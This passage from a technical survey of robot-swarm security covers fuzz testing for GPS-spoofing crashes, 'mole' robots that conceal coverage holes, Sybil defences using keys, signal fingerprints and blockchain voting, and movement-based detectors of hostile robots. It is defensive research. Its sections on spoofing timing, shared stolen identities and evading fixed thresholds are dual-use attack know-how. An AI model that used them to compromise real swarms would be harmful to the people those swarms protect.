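RSFuzz found none of the stalled or slow missions that SwarmFlawFinder had found in Adaptive Swarm. RSFuzz's score led the search toward obstacles, so drones crashed before they could run out of time. RSFuzz also has no rule that measures uncovered ground, so a tester looking for gaps in coverage has to add one.

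### False positions and false reassurance

*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) tests attacks in which false satellite signals sent to one drone make another hit an obstacle. The signals shift the first drone's measured position by only 5 or 10 m, because many defences ignore errors that small.

If the false signal is too short, the second drone still passes the obstacle on its usual side, and if it is too long, the drone passes on the other side. A duration in between may make it hit the obstacle. The tool ranks pairs of drones by influence, then searches for the right timing. Under one control algorithm, it caused crashes in 21% of missions with five drones and a 5 m error, and in 74% with fifteen drones and a 10 m error. Under a second algorithm, it found no such attack, which a developer might have taken as proof of safety.

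*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* describes a successor that tries every pair of drones. For each pair, it compares a mission without an attack to one with the longest possible attack. If the second drone passes the obstacle on different sides in the two missions, the tool repeatedly halves the range of attack durations until it finds a crash. For a 120-second mission, seven halvings narrow the range to less than a second. The successor took about four times as long to run as the original, but it found failures in 86.5% of missions under the algorithm that had seemed safe. The false signals lasted 1.15 seconds on average.

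A failed test shows that the simulated swarm has a weakness, and the developer can replay the test to find the cause. If the search finds no failures, a different method or a longer search might still find some. Simulations also leave out some real-world conditions. Neither version of SwarmFuzz simulated wind, for example, and both altered the position readings in software because the researchers had no transmitter.

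Some weaknesses do not come from faulty code. SocraticSwarm's deadline was too long, but the gap test works as designed when moles deceive it. Testing can measure how much ground the moles hide, but fixing the weakness requires changing which robots the swarm trusts.

The closest work to a test of a coverage swarm's rules is *Breaking the Formation*, in which Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas simulated false satellite positions in a swarm that spreads out with Lloyd's algorithm. For some starting layouts, a false position in a single round more than tripled the time the swarm took to settle. In the worst cases, the drones travelled about five times as far as usual. For other starting layouts, the swarm settled sooner than normal, though possibly in positions that suited the attacker. A tester who measured only speed would have counted the faster settling as an improvement. Ranganathan and colleagues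 warn that the changed layouts could create blind spots, but they did not measure the uncovered area.

### A test plan for a coverage swarm

The choice of attackers to simulate depends on what access a real one could get. A broad plan would include these:

| Simulated attacker | What the search should vary |
|---|---|
| Outside drone that avoids contact | Starting position, path and timing |
| Moles that report their true positions | Number and placement |
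| Antagonist | Target region, speed and degree of concealment |
| False satellite signals to one member | Choice of member, size and direction of the error, timing |
| Invented robots or users | Number, claimed positions and time of joining |

The tester should place the moles with arc cover or a better method. The number of moles needed is one measure of the swarm's exposure. Fuzzing also works with hostile insiders. In *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used it on robot teams and confirmed the attacks in simulation and on three real robots.

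The test plan should count crashes and missed deadlines as failures, but a swarm can finish on time and without crashing while leaving a hidden hole in its coverage. The plan therefore also needs a limit on hidden area, meaning ground that no honest robot watches, in holes that no honest robot reports. The acceptable size and duration of a hole depend on what the owner needs to detect. If an intruder could do damage in 90 seconds, a hole that lasts 90 seconds is a failure.

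A tester can find the hidden area in a simulator, but not from the swarm's own reports, because the simulator has every robot's true position and a record of which robots are hostile. The tester can lay a grid of points over the whole area to be covered and mark each point that has no honest robot within r. Neighbouring marked points form a hole, and the hole is hidden if none of its points lies in a cell that any honest robot computes for itself. With points 5 m apart, any round hole more than about 7 m across contains at least one grid point.

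The tester must not count the area that hostile robots sense as covered, because the map would then not show most of the hole in the ring of 24 citizens.

Hidden area is a poor guide for the search because it stays at zero until the last honest robot around a hole stops reporting it. The number of honest robots still reporting the hole is a better guide. In the ring, this number falls from 24 to zero as the moles take their places, so it shows whether the search is getting closer.

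Testers should compare each attack with a run without hostile robots, since some missions fail anyway. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, 2% to 6% of missions failed without hostile robots. Testers should also run each attack many times from different starting layouts and report the worst result as well as the average, because an attacker can wait for a favourable moment.

Research on robot patrols shows how to test a swarm from an outsider's viewpoint. Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, simulated an intruder that watches a patrol, learns when places go unvisited and makes one attempt before its time runs out. Against twelve robots, it succeeded 44% of the time on average, compared with 25% for an intruder that chose its time and place at random and 89% for one that could predict the patrol perfectly.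 Someone testing a coverage swarm could likewise simulate a learning attacker for a realistic estimate and one with complete information for the worst case. Ward and colleagues caution that such simulations do not replace a full exercise in which people attack the whole security system.

The last step is to repeat the most damaging attacks from simulation with real robots, some of them acting as moles, and to send a test vehicle through the area unannounced. Only detections by honest robots should count, since a real mole could report the test vehicle so that it appears honest, and later ignore an intruder.

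Field trials alone would take too many visits. If honest robots detect the vehicle at each of 300 randomly chosen places, the tester can be 95% confident that they watch at least 99% of the area. In an area of one square kilometre, the remaining 1% could be a single circular gap 113 m across. The vehicle should therefore go first to the places where the simulation predicts hidden gaps.

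## Deciding who may join the swarm

The gap test and Lloyd's algorithm accept any position in a robot's neighbour list, so an owner can block many attacks by controlling who joins the list. A swarm can require newcomers to hold a valid key, check that their radio signals come from where they claim to be, or let existing members vote them out. Each method stops different attackers, and a robot that passes all three may still fail to monitor its assigned area.

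### Keys and certificates

Chen and Ng describe a scheme in which the owner gives each robot a private signing key and a certificate before deployment. The certificate is a statement, signed by the owner, that the matching public key belongs to a member of the swarm. The robot signs its messages, and its neighbours check the signature with the robot's public key. They check the certificate with the owner's public key, which every robot carries. They can do this without having met the robot before or contacting the owner.

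A citizen can then ignore any position that arrives without a valid signature. An attacker without a certificate can't invent teammates, and its moles stay off the neighbour lists. However, a signature only shows who sent a position, so the position may still be false. If citizens locate their neighbours by camera instead, they have to match each robot they see with a signature they receive. Otherwise a mole can change their cells without sending anything.

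Experts disagree about how demanding this is. Gil and colleagues argue that keys are a poor fit for robot teams because users come and go, and managing their keys requires a trusted authority and a lot of computation. Chen and Ng are less worried about computation. They point out that even the first Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, was about as powerful as a late-1990s PC, and that small embedded devices can now run public-key cryptography.

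Deciding who gets a certificate is the harder part. The owner of a closed swarm can issue all the certificates before deployment, but an open swarm needs somebody to vouch for robots that join afterwards. Gil and colleagues cite Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which proves that one participant can always pose as many participants in a practical distributed network without a central authority.

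The choice of keys also determines how much an attacker gains by capturing a robot. If all the robots share one key, the attacker gets it with the first capture. Chen and Ng consider a shared key sufficient only against outsiders who listen but don't send messages. With individual certificates, the attacker gains one identity, which it can use until the swarm revokes it.

Another option is to give each robot a random selection of keys from a larger pool. A captured robot then reveals only its own selection, but two honest neighbours may have no key in common. If the chance of sharing a key is 90%, a robot with six neighbours can authenticate all of them only 53% of the time. In a coverage swarm, a robot would leave the neighbours it can't authenticate out of its cell calculation, which would cause false alarms. Chen and Ng also describe a version in which a control centre broadcasts temporary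 keys that only robots with the right preloaded keys can read. With a careful choice of preloaded keys, the centre can exclude a robot it knows has been captured.

Identifying the robot to exclude is often harder than excluding it. Chen and Ng propose that robots keep signed records of which others they have met in each time interval and exchange these records when they meet. If no robot has met a particular one for several intervals, the others treat it as suspicious, because someone may have taken it away to tamper with it. The method assumes that every robot normally meets another in each interval. It also wouldn't detect a robot that an attacker hacked by radio or altered before deployment, since that robot was never missing.

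### Checking where a signal comes from

Gil and colleagues designed a method to stop Sybil attacks without distributing keys. An attacker can put any name and location in a message but can't fully control how the signal travels. Part of the signal reaches the receiver directly, and part arrives after bouncing off walls and other objects. The method uses the pattern formed by the signal's strength from each direction, which the researchers call a spatial fingerprint.

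Measuring this pattern normally takes a large array of antennas, which is too bulky for a small drone. The researchers' quadrotors, which act as the servers, each carry two ordinary antennas 20 cm apart and spin in place while the users transmit. Software combines the readings from different orientations as if they came from a large array, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. One spin is enough to measure every user within range.

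An attacker might change its transmitting power for each false user to make the signals look different. The method therefore uses the ratio of the readings at the two antennas. Doubling the power doubles both readings, so the ratio stays the same.

The server then gives each user i a confidence weight between 0 and 1:

wᵢ = hᵢ × (1 − sᵢ₁) × (1 − sᵢ₂) × …

The honesty score hᵢ is close to 1 if the signal comes from the direction of the user's reported location. The similarity score sᵢⱼ is close to 1 if users i and j have the same fingerprint, and the product includes every user other than i. If an attacker reports its false users at locations scattered around the area, they get low honesty scores because all their signals come from one place. If it reports them all in its own direction instead, their high similarity scores expose them.

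The scores allow for measurement error. The combined error in a user's direction was about 2.7 degrees in the researchers' laboratory. With that error, the paper's formula allows a signal to be up to 6.7 degrees off in one angle without lowering the honesty score. At 10 degrees, the score drops to about 0.02.

Gil and colleagues tested the method in a room with walls and obstacles, where one attacker invented two to nine extra users. They classed every user with a weight below 0.5 as false, and compared the results with those of an older method that uses only signal strength.

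| Attacker | False users caught by fingerprint | Real users wrongly flagged | False users caught by signal strength | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

For coverage, the servers don't have to decide which users are real. They multiply each user's peak in the importance map by that user's weight:

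φ(q) = w₁φ₁(q) + w₂φ₂(q) + …

Lloyd's algorithm then runs as usual on the new map. In the earlier example, one server has four real users with a mean position of 2, and twelve false users at 10 draw it to 8. If the real users have weights of 0.95 and the false ones 0.05, the server goes to

(4 × 0.95 × 2 + 12 × 0.05 × 10) / (4 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.05) = 13.6 / 4.4 ≈ 3.1

To draw the server to 8 again, the attacker would have to report its twelve users at 46 instead of 10, which the server could reject as outside the area. Inventing more users also has limited benefit, because each new one has the same fingerprint and so lowers the weights of all the others.

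The server could instead discard every user with a weight below 0.5. It would then stay at 2 if it made no mistakes, but a single false user that passed would draw it to 3.6. Gil and colleagues recommend weights for coverage because they limit the damage from such mistakes, but some tasks require a yes-or-no decision. When they used the cutoff to protect their delivery drone, its route averaged 12 m, close to the 11 m it would have flown without false customers.

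In the coverage experiments, the weighted servers ended up an average of 3 cm from their best positions, even when more than 75% of the users were false. (The paper's detailed results, from 12 runs, give 2 cm.) Without protection, the average was 3.77 m.

These results come from indoor tests, where reflections make fingerprints easier to tell apart. The researchers also ran tests in a chamber that absorbs reflections, to imitate open space. When the attacker was exactly in line with a real user, the real user's weight fell well below 1. An attacker outdoors might therefore discredit an honest user by lining up with it. Separating the two by only 3 degrees, or 2.6 m at a distance of 50 m, restored most of the weight, as did putting a metal reflector in the chamber.

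The method also assumes that each attacker has one antenna and that the servers are honest. Gil and colleagues expect it to work for checking servers too, but left that to future work. Several papers extend the idea:

- *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes robots that need only one antenna. Small tags on the robot reflect incoming signals in turn, which gives it a more detailed profile of the sender.
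- In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), robots ask their neighbours for help in deciding whom to reject.
- *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) considers several attackers that work together to avoid detection by radio.

### Letting the members vote

An open swarm can also admit newcomers provisionally and remove those that behave badly. Without a central authority, the robots need a trustworthy way to record and count their votes. Some researchers use a blockchain, a shared record that many robots store and extend in blocks. Each block contains a digital digest of the one before, so altering an old entry invalidates every later block. The blockchain can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that the robots run and whose results they agree on.

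The voting method grew out of a token system described in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) and tested on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles, 25% of them white, and estimated the white share. To send an estimate, a robot had to deposit 40 tokens. If the estimate was too far from the swarm's current average, the smart contract rejected it and divided the deposit among the robots whose estimates it had accepted. Robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and lost their influence. With nine Byzantine robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points.

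The swarm in these experiments had fixed membership. Strobel and colleagues warn that an open swarm would be exposed to Sybil attacks, and that the blockchain becomes unreliable if attackers control more than half the robots. They also note that smarter Byzantine robots could get around their simple contract.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues tested such robots in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026). A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that governs itself through smart contracts. Their "smart" Byzantine robots read the public contract and report a value 9 points below the swarm's average, just inside a rejection limit of 10 points. They add a little random noise so that their reports aren't identical. Zakir and colleagues attribute the 10-point limit to the earlier study by Strobel and colleagues, which gives it as 20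 points.

A simple calculation shows how far this can shift the result. Suppose every honest robot reports 25% and a share f of the swarm is smart Byzantine robots. The average then settles at

25 − 9f / (1 − f)

The average is 20.5% if a third of the robots are Byzantine and 16% if half are. Once Byzantine robots make up more than about 53% of the swarm, the contract rejects the honest estimates because they are more than 10 points from the average, and the swarm's estimate falls toward zero.

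Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots decide whom to reject:

1. About every eight minutes, each robot looks for suspicious estimates.
2. If half of the swarm, and at least five robots, ask for a removal, the smart contract opens a vote.
3. The eligible robots submit lists of suspects while the blockchain grows by five blocks, which takes at least 75 seconds.
4. The contract removes every robot that appears on at least 50% of the lists and has at least five votes against it.

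Each robot can keep secret how it chooses suspects, so an attacker has no published limit to stay under. In the experiments, the honest robots first looked for three or more nearly identical estimates, which might indicate collusion, and then for outliers. The Byzantine robots tried to vote out honest robots whose estimates were closest to the average.

Newcomers go through a probation period in which they must contribute α valid estimates before they can vote. Founding members can vote at once. The swarm also limits arrivals by admitting two or three robots for each one it removes. In two of the three experiments, more robots joined after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes. Zakir and colleagues ran ten one-hour simulations for each setting, with α at 1 and at 10.

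| Experiment | Starting swarm | Newcomers | With α = 1 | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing existing Byzantine robots | 12 robots, 4 of them Byzantine | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine | More honest robots lost their place | Fewer wrongful removals, and more smart Byzantine robots caught |
| Preventing a takeover | 12 honest robots | All Byzantine, two per removal plus the timed arrivals | Byzantine share reached 100% and stayed high | Share reached 80%, then fell below 33% |
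| Growing safely | 12 honest robots | Two per removal plus the timed arrivals, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine | More Byzantine robots remained | Smart Byzantine robots fell almost to zero, and the swarm nearly doubled |

The longer probation (α = 10) gave better results overall, especially against a takeover. With α = 1, Byzantine newcomers could vote almost immediately and removed founding members. Only founding members can add blocks to the blockchain, so removing enough of them stopped the voting. With α = 10, the founders had time to remove the newcomers first.

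The fall in Byzantine robots from 80% of the swarm to below 33% is only partly reassuring, because their share did not drop below 33% until the last 15 minutes, when the researchers stopped adding them. Before that, two more joined each time the swarm removed one, so each removal left the swarm with one more Byzantine robot than before. A real attacker might not stop, so a swarm under attack would do better to admit no robots until voting has removed the Byzantine ones it already has.

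The voters also had trouble telling honest robots from smart Byzantine ones. In the first experiment, smart Byzantine robots still made up about a third of the swarm with either value of α, though the swarm's estimate stayed within 5 points of the truth. Honest robots also lost their places, partly because their estimates became similar as the swarm converged, and the voters mistook this for collusion. The smart robots had been designed to evade the old limit, so an attacker that spread out its estimates to avoid looking like a group might do better against the new method.

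The researchers also tried the takeover experiment on physical robots, starting with eight and allowing up to 24. The swarm's size changed much as in simulation, but they ran each combination of α and attacker only once.

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticize the earlier token systems for lacking formal guarantees against coordinated groups. In their system, a decision requires more than two-thirds of the tokens that robots can deposit on it. A higher requirement would let attackers with less than a third of the tokens block every decision by abstaining, and a lower one would let them hold most of the deposited tokens and decide the result. Pacheco and colleagues tested the system on 12 robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. With up to four attackers, the robots rejected every proposal that began with an attacker's false observation. The guarantee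 applies to tokens, so it still depends on giving them to newcomers fairly.

### Testing the controls against moles

Network security is relevant to moles because they have to get onto the neighbour lists. If citizens accept only signed positions, moles need keys from captured members to do that. Sanghvi and colleagues set aside the existing work on network security as irrelevant because moles attack through their physical positions.

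The attacker may need fewer captured robots than moles, because several moles can share a stolen identity. In the ring of 24 citizens, eight moles hide the hole. If all eight used the same identity, 16 of the citizens would hear it from two places at once. But if the moles alternated between two identities around the ring, no citizen with a 60 m radio would hear either identity from more than one place. Citizens that exchanged records of whom they had met, as Chen and Ng propose, could discover that each identity was in four places.

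Fingerprints prevent a simpler version of the attack, in which one strong transmitter at the centre of the hole fakes all eight moles. Eight of the citizens would not detect the deception, because the false mole nearest to each lies in exactly the same direction as the transmitter. The other 16 would measure signals arriving from at least 29 degrees away from the reported positions, and the alarm would return once they rejected the false moles. This assumes that every citizen can measure fingerprints, whereas Gil and colleagues equipped only their servers to do so.

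Real moles pass the fingerprint test because each is a separate robot with its own radio, and its signals come from the position it reports. The test therefore forces the attacker to bring eight robots, but it does not stop them once they arrive.

The voting study doesn't show whether members would remove moles, because its robots judged estimates of a floor pattern. A mole can report its true position and the correct answer to any such question. The citizens around it all pass the gap test, so they may have no reason to put it on their lists. If members remove no moles, the limit on arrivals slows the attacker only a little. If two robots joined at each of the set times, all eight moles could be in place after 16 minutes.

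Probation doesn't help either, because a mole doesn't need a vote to affect the citizens' cells and does so as soon as it joins. A coverage swarm could leave newcomers out of its neighbour lists until they had proved themselves, for instance by reporting test vehicles. But honest newcomers would then cause false alarms during probation, and a patient mole could report every vehicle until it passed.

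The shared record may be more useful against moles than the vote. If every robot entered its position and any gap it had found, the members could check each other's cells and vote against any robot that had not reported a gap it found. Zakir and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would work only in a slow swarm. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels at least 75 m during a vote, so the gap that prompted the vote may have closed or moved by the time the swarm removes the robot.

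## Detecting hostile robots from their movements

A hostile robot with a valid key and truthful position reports can pass every admission check, but it still has to go where the attacker needs it, which is often not where an honest robot would go. The swarm can look for this difference by learning from examples how honest robots move, or by checking each move against the swarm's written rules.

Wenger and colleagues built a detector that learns only from examples of honest behaviour, because examples of attacks are scarce and an antagonist could avoid the tricks on any fixed list. The detector uses the positions that all the robots broadcast every three seconds, and treats each robot's change in position from one broadcast to the next as one move.

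### Scoring a single move

A move that is normal in one place may be suspicious in another, so the detector starts by describing the robot's surroundings. It lists the other robots, the area's corners and the nearest point on each edge. Each entry has five numbers: two for direction, one for distance on a logarithmic scale, and two that mark the entry as a robot or part of the border. For ten robots in a four-sided area, the list has 17 entries. An earlier version listed only robots and corners, and had trouble judging the shape of areas with long edges.

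The length of the list depends on the swarm and the area. A long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a list entry by entry, condenses this list into a summary of fixed length. The detector can therefore work with swarms of different sizes.

The next step is to estimate how likely an honest robot in those surroundings would be to make the observed move. Wenger and colleagues use a normalizing flow for this. It is a neural network that starts with a simple probability distribution, such as one in which all values in a range are equally likely, and learns to stretch and squeeze it until it matches the moves of honest robots. Every step is reversible. To score a move, the network traces it back to the simple distribution and corrects for the stretching along the way:

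p(a | s) = pᵤ(T⁻¹(a | s)) · |det J|

Here a is the move, s is the summary of the surroundings, pᵤ is the simple distribution and T is the learned transformation. J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹ with respect to a, and its determinant measures the stretching.

Suppose that honest robots in some situation always move between 0.9 and 1.1 m, with all distances in that range equally likely. The flow could start with a number u that has a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and convert it to a distance in metres with T(u) = 0.9 + 0.2u. A move of 1.0 m corresponds to u = 0.5. Since T squeezes a range of length 1 into a range of length 0.2, the density becomes five times as high, so the move scores 5. A move of 0.5 m corresponds to u = −2, which is outside the starting range, so it scores zero. The real network learns curved transformations that change with the surroundings.

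The researchers trained the network on 350 simulated runs of normal behaviour, which contained 37,249 moves. Each run had 3 to 20 robots in a randomly generated area with 3 to 8 corners. Training adjusts the network to score these moves as high as possible.

### From unusual moves to a verdict

Even honest robots sometimes make unusual moves, so the detector needs a criterion for judging a series of moves. Wenger and colleagues compared three such criteria.

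The naive criterion flags a robot as soon as one move scores below a threshold. If each move by an honest robot has an independent 5% chance of scoring below it, this criterion will flag 54% of honest robots within 15 moves and 92% within 50.

The binomial criterion counts the low-scoring moves. If a fraction f of honest moves score below the threshold, the probability that an honest robot makes exactly k such moves out of n is

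C(n, k) fᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of n. The criterion flags the robot if this probability is below the permitted rate of false alarms. With both rates at 5%, a robot that has made 20 moves can have three low scores without being suspicious, but not four. The printed formula has a flaw that appears in longer missions. After 59 moves, it would flag a robot with no low scores at all, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The simulated runs stop at 50 moves. Using the probability of k or more low scores would solve the problem.

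The mean criterion averages the logarithms of all the robot's scores and flags the robot if the average is below a threshold h:

(1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ) < h

The logarithm makes extremely unlikely moves count heavily. In the researchers' validation runs, honest moves averaged about 5.8. Suppose h is 4, and a robot makes 19 moves that each contribute 5.8 and one impossible-looking jump that contributes −60. Its average is 2.5, which is below h, so the single jump exposes it. Under the binomial criterion, the jump would count as just one low score and the robot would pass.

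### How well it worked

The researchers set the thresholds using 100 more normal runs, then tested the detector on 1,000 simulated runs for each of the five antagonist strategies, with one antagonist per run. With the mean criterion, the detector caught at least 80% of each type of antagonist and flagged fewer than 5% of the honest robots. The binomial criterion was slightly better at catching antagonists that made several unusual moves, but it was unsuitable for the spoofing robot, whose reports contain only one jump. Both the binomial and naive criteria exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

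The researchers then tested the detector in 206 runs with three to five physical robots. It had trained only on simulations, and it caught slightly fewer antagonists than before. Spoofing was the clearest problem, because the jump in position was often short in the small test area. In the example above, a jump that contributed −10 instead of −60 would leave the average at 5.0, and the robot would go undetected. The naive criterion caught most spoofing robots in these runs, and it raised fewer false alarms because the runs were short.

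The mean criterion can also clear an antagonist that it has already flagged. Suppose an antagonist's first five moves each contribute 0, and its later, honest-looking moves each contribute 5.8. Its average rises above 4 on the 17th move. Something similar happened when honest neighbours pushed an aggressive Weibull robot out of reach of its target, and the robot began to behave normally.

The detector caught 88.3% of aggressive Weibull robots overall and 96.1% of those that reached their target, so at least two-thirds of the ones it missed never reached theirs. This is reassuring about that strategy, but a more patient attacker might deliberately alternate suspicious moves with honest ones. Averaging over recent moves only would discard old suspicious moves sooner but give new ones more weight.

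Detection also takes time. For most strategies, the detection rate levelled off after 10 to 20 moves, or 30 to 60 seconds. The sneaky robot took longest because it started late. In the earlier example of three robots on a line, the honest robots had almost finished making way for the antagonist after five rounds, so an antagonist may hold its region for a while before the swarm identifies it.

### What a flag is worth

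When a swarm has many more honest robots than hostile ones, most of the robots a detector flags can be honest, even if it rarely flags an honest robot by mistake. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hostile robots and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In a swarm of 20 robots, one of them hostile, it will flag 0.8 hostile robots on average and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 honest ones, so a flagged robot is hostile only 46% of the time.

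Wenger and colleagues also tested a 1% limit on false alarms. The table shows how the limit and swarm size affect the value of a flag when one robot is hostile. The 60% detection rate is an assumption, used to show what happens if the stricter limit makes the detector miss more hostile robots.

| Robots | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Hostile robots flagged | Honest robots flagged | Chance that a flagged robot is hostile |
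|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| 20 | 1% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 20 | 1% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 76% |
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 38% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable even if the detection rate falls, but at a detection rate of 60% the antagonist keeps its region in two missions out of five. Detection is likely to fall most for antagonists that deviate only slightly. It also dropped more between simulation and the physical robots at the 1% limit than at the 5% limit.

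At the 5% rate, a swarm of 20 honest robots would produce one false flag per mission on average. The swarm could lose more honest robots than that if it excludes each robot the first time it is flagged, because the detector reclassifies robots every three seconds and some honest ones fall below the threshold only briefly. An owner might therefore investigate a flagged robot first, for example by ordering it to drive elsewhere, and exclude it only if it fails that check too.

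### Checking moves against the rules

In a swarm that uses plain Lloyd's algorithm, any robot that knows its neighbours' positions can use a simpler test. It calculates where a neighbour should go next and compares that with where the neighbour actually goes. Wenger and colleagues chose to learn normal behaviour because some swarms have learned or partly random controllers, whose correct moves are hard to specify.

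Rule-based detection is harder when a robot can't see everything its neighbour is reacting to. Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi studied this in *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Industrial Cooperative Robotic Systems* (2014), using simulated forklifts that must slow down when another approaches from the right. A forklift that stops at a junction may be misbehaving, or it may be giving way to one that the observer can't see.

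Each forklift in their system runs a monitor that works as follows:

1. It records the path of a neighbouring forklift and the positions of any others it can see.
2. It works out where hidden forklifts would have to be, or not be, for the path to follow the rules.
3. If no arrangement of hidden forklifts explains the path, it classes the neighbour as uncooperative. Otherwise it gives the neighbour the benefit of the doubt.
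4. It exchanges these maps with other monitors, which may be able to see that a supposedly hidden forklift isn't there.

The monitors keep only the explanations that fit all the shared maps. In simulations with one forklift that stopped when it shouldn't have, sharing maps made a large difference.

| Monitors | Detected without sharing | Detected with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 66.7% |
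| 6 | 33.3% | 89.3% |
| More than 6 | About 34% | About 93% |

*Dynamic Distributed Intrusion Detection for Secure Multi–Robot Systems* (Fagiolini, Babboni and Bicchi, 2009) describes monitors that combine observations from different moments. *Distributed misbehavior monitors for socially organized autonomous systems* (Fagiolini, Dini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that generates the monitors' code from a formal description of the rules, and demonstrates the method on self-driving cars, forklifts and power plants.

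When robots share observations, a hostile robot could also lie about what it sees, for example by inventing a neighbour that excuses an accomplice's behaviour. In *Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots*, Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues propose two checks on each reported position. The robot must have been able to get there from its last confirmed position, and at least m + 1 reports must agree to tolerate m liars. At least m + 1 honest robots must therefore be able to see each robot, and most of the robots around it must be honest.

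### Rules that fit one attack

Sargeant also favours rules, but his describe signs of known attacks instead of correct behaviour. He argues that learning what is normal is not viable for swarms because no two deployments start alike, many swarms behave partly at random, and each robot sees only its own surroundings.

Wenger and colleagues' results are evidence against the first part of this argument. Their detector evaluates each move in the context of its surroundings, so it doesn't need the whole swarm to behave the same way every time. But it does need every robot's position, which Sargeant's robots would not have. He also has much simpler robots in mind, some with 8-bit processors. The network's 25,887 weights would take about 100 kilobytes at four bytes each, which may be too much for the simplest robots.

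Sargeant tested his rules on a swarm whose members guide a searcher to a target. Hostile robots found the target, drove away in a straight line while broadcasting false directions, and stopped when they reached a wall. He added separate detection robots, which removed any robot that seemed to have travelled too far in a straight line or stood still. In one setting, with 90 honest relay robots and 10 hostile ones, the searcher always reached its target with the detection robots and never without them.

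Despite these gains, the detection robots removed many honest robots. In tests of the rule against standing still, the number of false alarms was typically about half the number of honest robots. In some of the combined tests with few honest robots, the detection robots removed every honest robot. Sargeant wanted to show that detection was possible, and notes that better settings could reduce the false alarms. His swarm could also spare many of its relay robots, but in a coverage swarm each removal may leave part of the area uncovered. The rule against standing still would be useless for a swarm that has settled under Lloyd's algorithm, because every honest robot is then standing still.

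### Several antagonists and newer detectors

In their 2026 study of a swarm that guards a moving herd, Wenger and colleagues found that the number of hostile robots did not affect the detector's performance, and that a limited amount of new data was enough to adapt it to new settings. One likely reason the number had no effect is that the detector judges each robot separately, and honest robots respond to hostile and honest neighbours in the same way.

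Several antagonists may act independently or plan their moves together as a team. In a team, one antagonist could openly push the honest robots aside and accept being caught, while another settled in the target region with moves that were normal for its new surroundings. None of the experiments described here tests a movement detector against such a team.

Detection is also harder when a robot's neighbours keep changing. *Adaptive malicious robot detection in dynamic topologies* (Cavorsi, Jadhav and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier methods often assume a robot can observe the same neighbours for a long time. In a moving swarm, an antagonist may leave a robot's range before the robot has seen enough to judge it. Robots could share their scores, but they would then have to trust one another's reports.

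*High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection* (2025) presents a learned detector that compares robots' paths with their mission orders. It recognized explicit violations almost perfectly, which suggests it would suit robots with assigned routes better than a swarm that chooses its own positions.

In *SyncSBC* (2026), each robot compares its own estimate of what the swarm is doing with the estimates the others report. One test halted a single robot while the rest spread out, and another gave two robots different controllers. The system flagged all three. However, each robot scores itself, so the method works for a faulty robot that reports its score accurately, but a hostile one could report that it was fine.

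### Whether movement would give moles away

Nobody appears to have tested any of these detectors on moles. Whether they would detect one probably depends on how the swarm moves. If the members keep a formation or follow a route, a mole can keep pace with them, and its movements may look no different from theirs.

In a swarm that uses Lloyd's algorithm, moles would find it harder to hide both themselves and the hole. In the ring of 24 citizens, each of the eight moles stands 70 m from the middle of the hole, but the centroid of its cell is only 53 m away from the middle, so an honest robot in its place would move 17 m inward. A detector with all the robots' positions could notice a mole that stayed where it was. If the moles moved to their centroids to avoid suspicion and the citizens stayed in place, 16 of the citizens would each have a cell corner 30.4 m away, just outside their sensing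 radius of 30 m, and would report the hole.

Rule-based monitors that don't know every robot's position might still fail to flag the moles. If there were an honest robot 40 m farther into the hole from each mole, it would cover the ground that the mole leaves unwatched, and the mole would have no reason to move or report a gap. The nearest citizen would be 70 m from such a robot, beyond the 60 m radio range. Even if all 24 citizens shared what they knew, they couldn't rule out eight honest robots in the middle of the hole, so the monitors wouldn't flag the moles. The citizens could instead require confirmation that those robots exist, but they would then also suspect honest robots next to any ground beyond the citizens' radio range.

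## Keeping the area covered when some robots cannot be trusted

After a hostile robot is flagged, the honest robots still have to take over the area it holds to restore coverage, sometimes with only weak evidence that it is hostile. They can also arrange themselves so that a few hostile robots do little harm even if nobody identifies them.

### Ignoring a suspect

The simplest response is for every honest robot to drop the suspect from its neighbour list. On the line from 0 to 1, an antagonist that stays at 0.6 confines two honest robots to 0.12 and 0.36. Once they ignore it, the right-hand robot's cell extends to the end of the line. If that robot can travel far enough in one round, it moves directly to 0.62, and the two robots later settle at 0.25 and 0.75. The point 0.6 is then back in an honest robot's cell, and the coverage cost, counting only honest robots, falls from 0.089 to 0.021.

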